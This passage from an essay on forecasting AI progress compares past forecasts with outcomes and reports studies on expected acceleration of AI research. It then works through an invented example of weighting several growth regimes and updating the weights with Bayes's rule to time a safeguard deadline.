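| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 |
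| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

If AI as a whole moves faster than people expect, nearly every forecast will be too low for the same reason, so these six misses in one direction are closer to one large mistake than to six separate ones. If progress slowed, forecasts could be too high by just as much.

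Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They found in February 2026 that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Participants in a separate survey also overestimated that score, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Forecasters therefore had no uniform bias that a simple correction could remove.

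Todd attributes the misses partly to uncertainty about a change in trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. Todd had also given too little weight to a further acceleration.

Forecasts of an acceleration caused by AI research have no track record yet. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

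The participants also said how certain evidence would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Success on research tasks lasting a day would hardly change either group's view, because many already expected it by 2027. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. With so few participants, these numbers are only a rough guide to what informed people believe.

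AI forecasters may eventually help. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unclear whether they do as well on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Forecasting a change of regime involves many such questions, and there are few past cases to learn from.

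### Forecasting with several regimes

Todd's halfway forecasts averaged two possible futures. If an index could keep rising by 15 points a year or slow back down to 8 points a year, a halfway forecast predicts a gain of 23 points in two years. The real gain would probably be close to 30 or 16, so the forecast would be about 7 points off in either case. A forecaster can instead keep the possibilities separate and give each a weight.

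Suppose the invented index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a developer needs a new safeguard once it has gained another 45. An analyst considers four regimes:

| What happens next | Weight | Gain in two years | Time until a gain of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows to 5 points a year | 15% | 10 | 9 years |
| It continues at 15 points a year | 50% | 30 | 3 years |
| It jumps 10 points, then continues at 15 a year | 15% | 40 | 2 years 4 months |
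| It doubles to 30 points a year | 20% | 60 | 1 year 6 months |

The weighted average gain is 34.5 points, not far from the 30 that a single line predicts. But under the single line, the deadline is three years away, while the mixture gives a 20% chance that it comes in 18 months and a 35% chance that it comes within 28 months.

If finishing the safeguard late is four times as bad as building it early without needing to, the developer should prepare for any deadline that has at least a 20% chance of being the real one. The 18-month deadline just meets that threshold, but it would not if the analyst had given the doubled pace a weight of 10%, so the decision depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of weight.

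New data can correct the weights through Bayes's rule, but slowly at first. Suppose the index gains 12 points in the next six months, measured with an error of about 2 points. The weight on a doubled pace would rise from 20% to 60%. A second analyst, who began with only 5% on a doubled pace and 65% on the old one, would raise the weight on a doubled pace to 23%. If the index has gained 30 points after a full year, the two analysts' weights would be 97% and 88%. A developer who waited until then for them to largely agree would have only six months left to build the safeguard.

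An analyst can base the initial weights on past technologies, evidence about AI's role in research, and forecasters' views. Past technologies give very different rates depending on which cases one counts, and experts disagree about the rest. A mixture also assigns zero probability to any regime its author left out. The analyst can reserve some weight, perhaps 5%, for a pace outside the list, but both that weight and its associated deadline would be judgements too.
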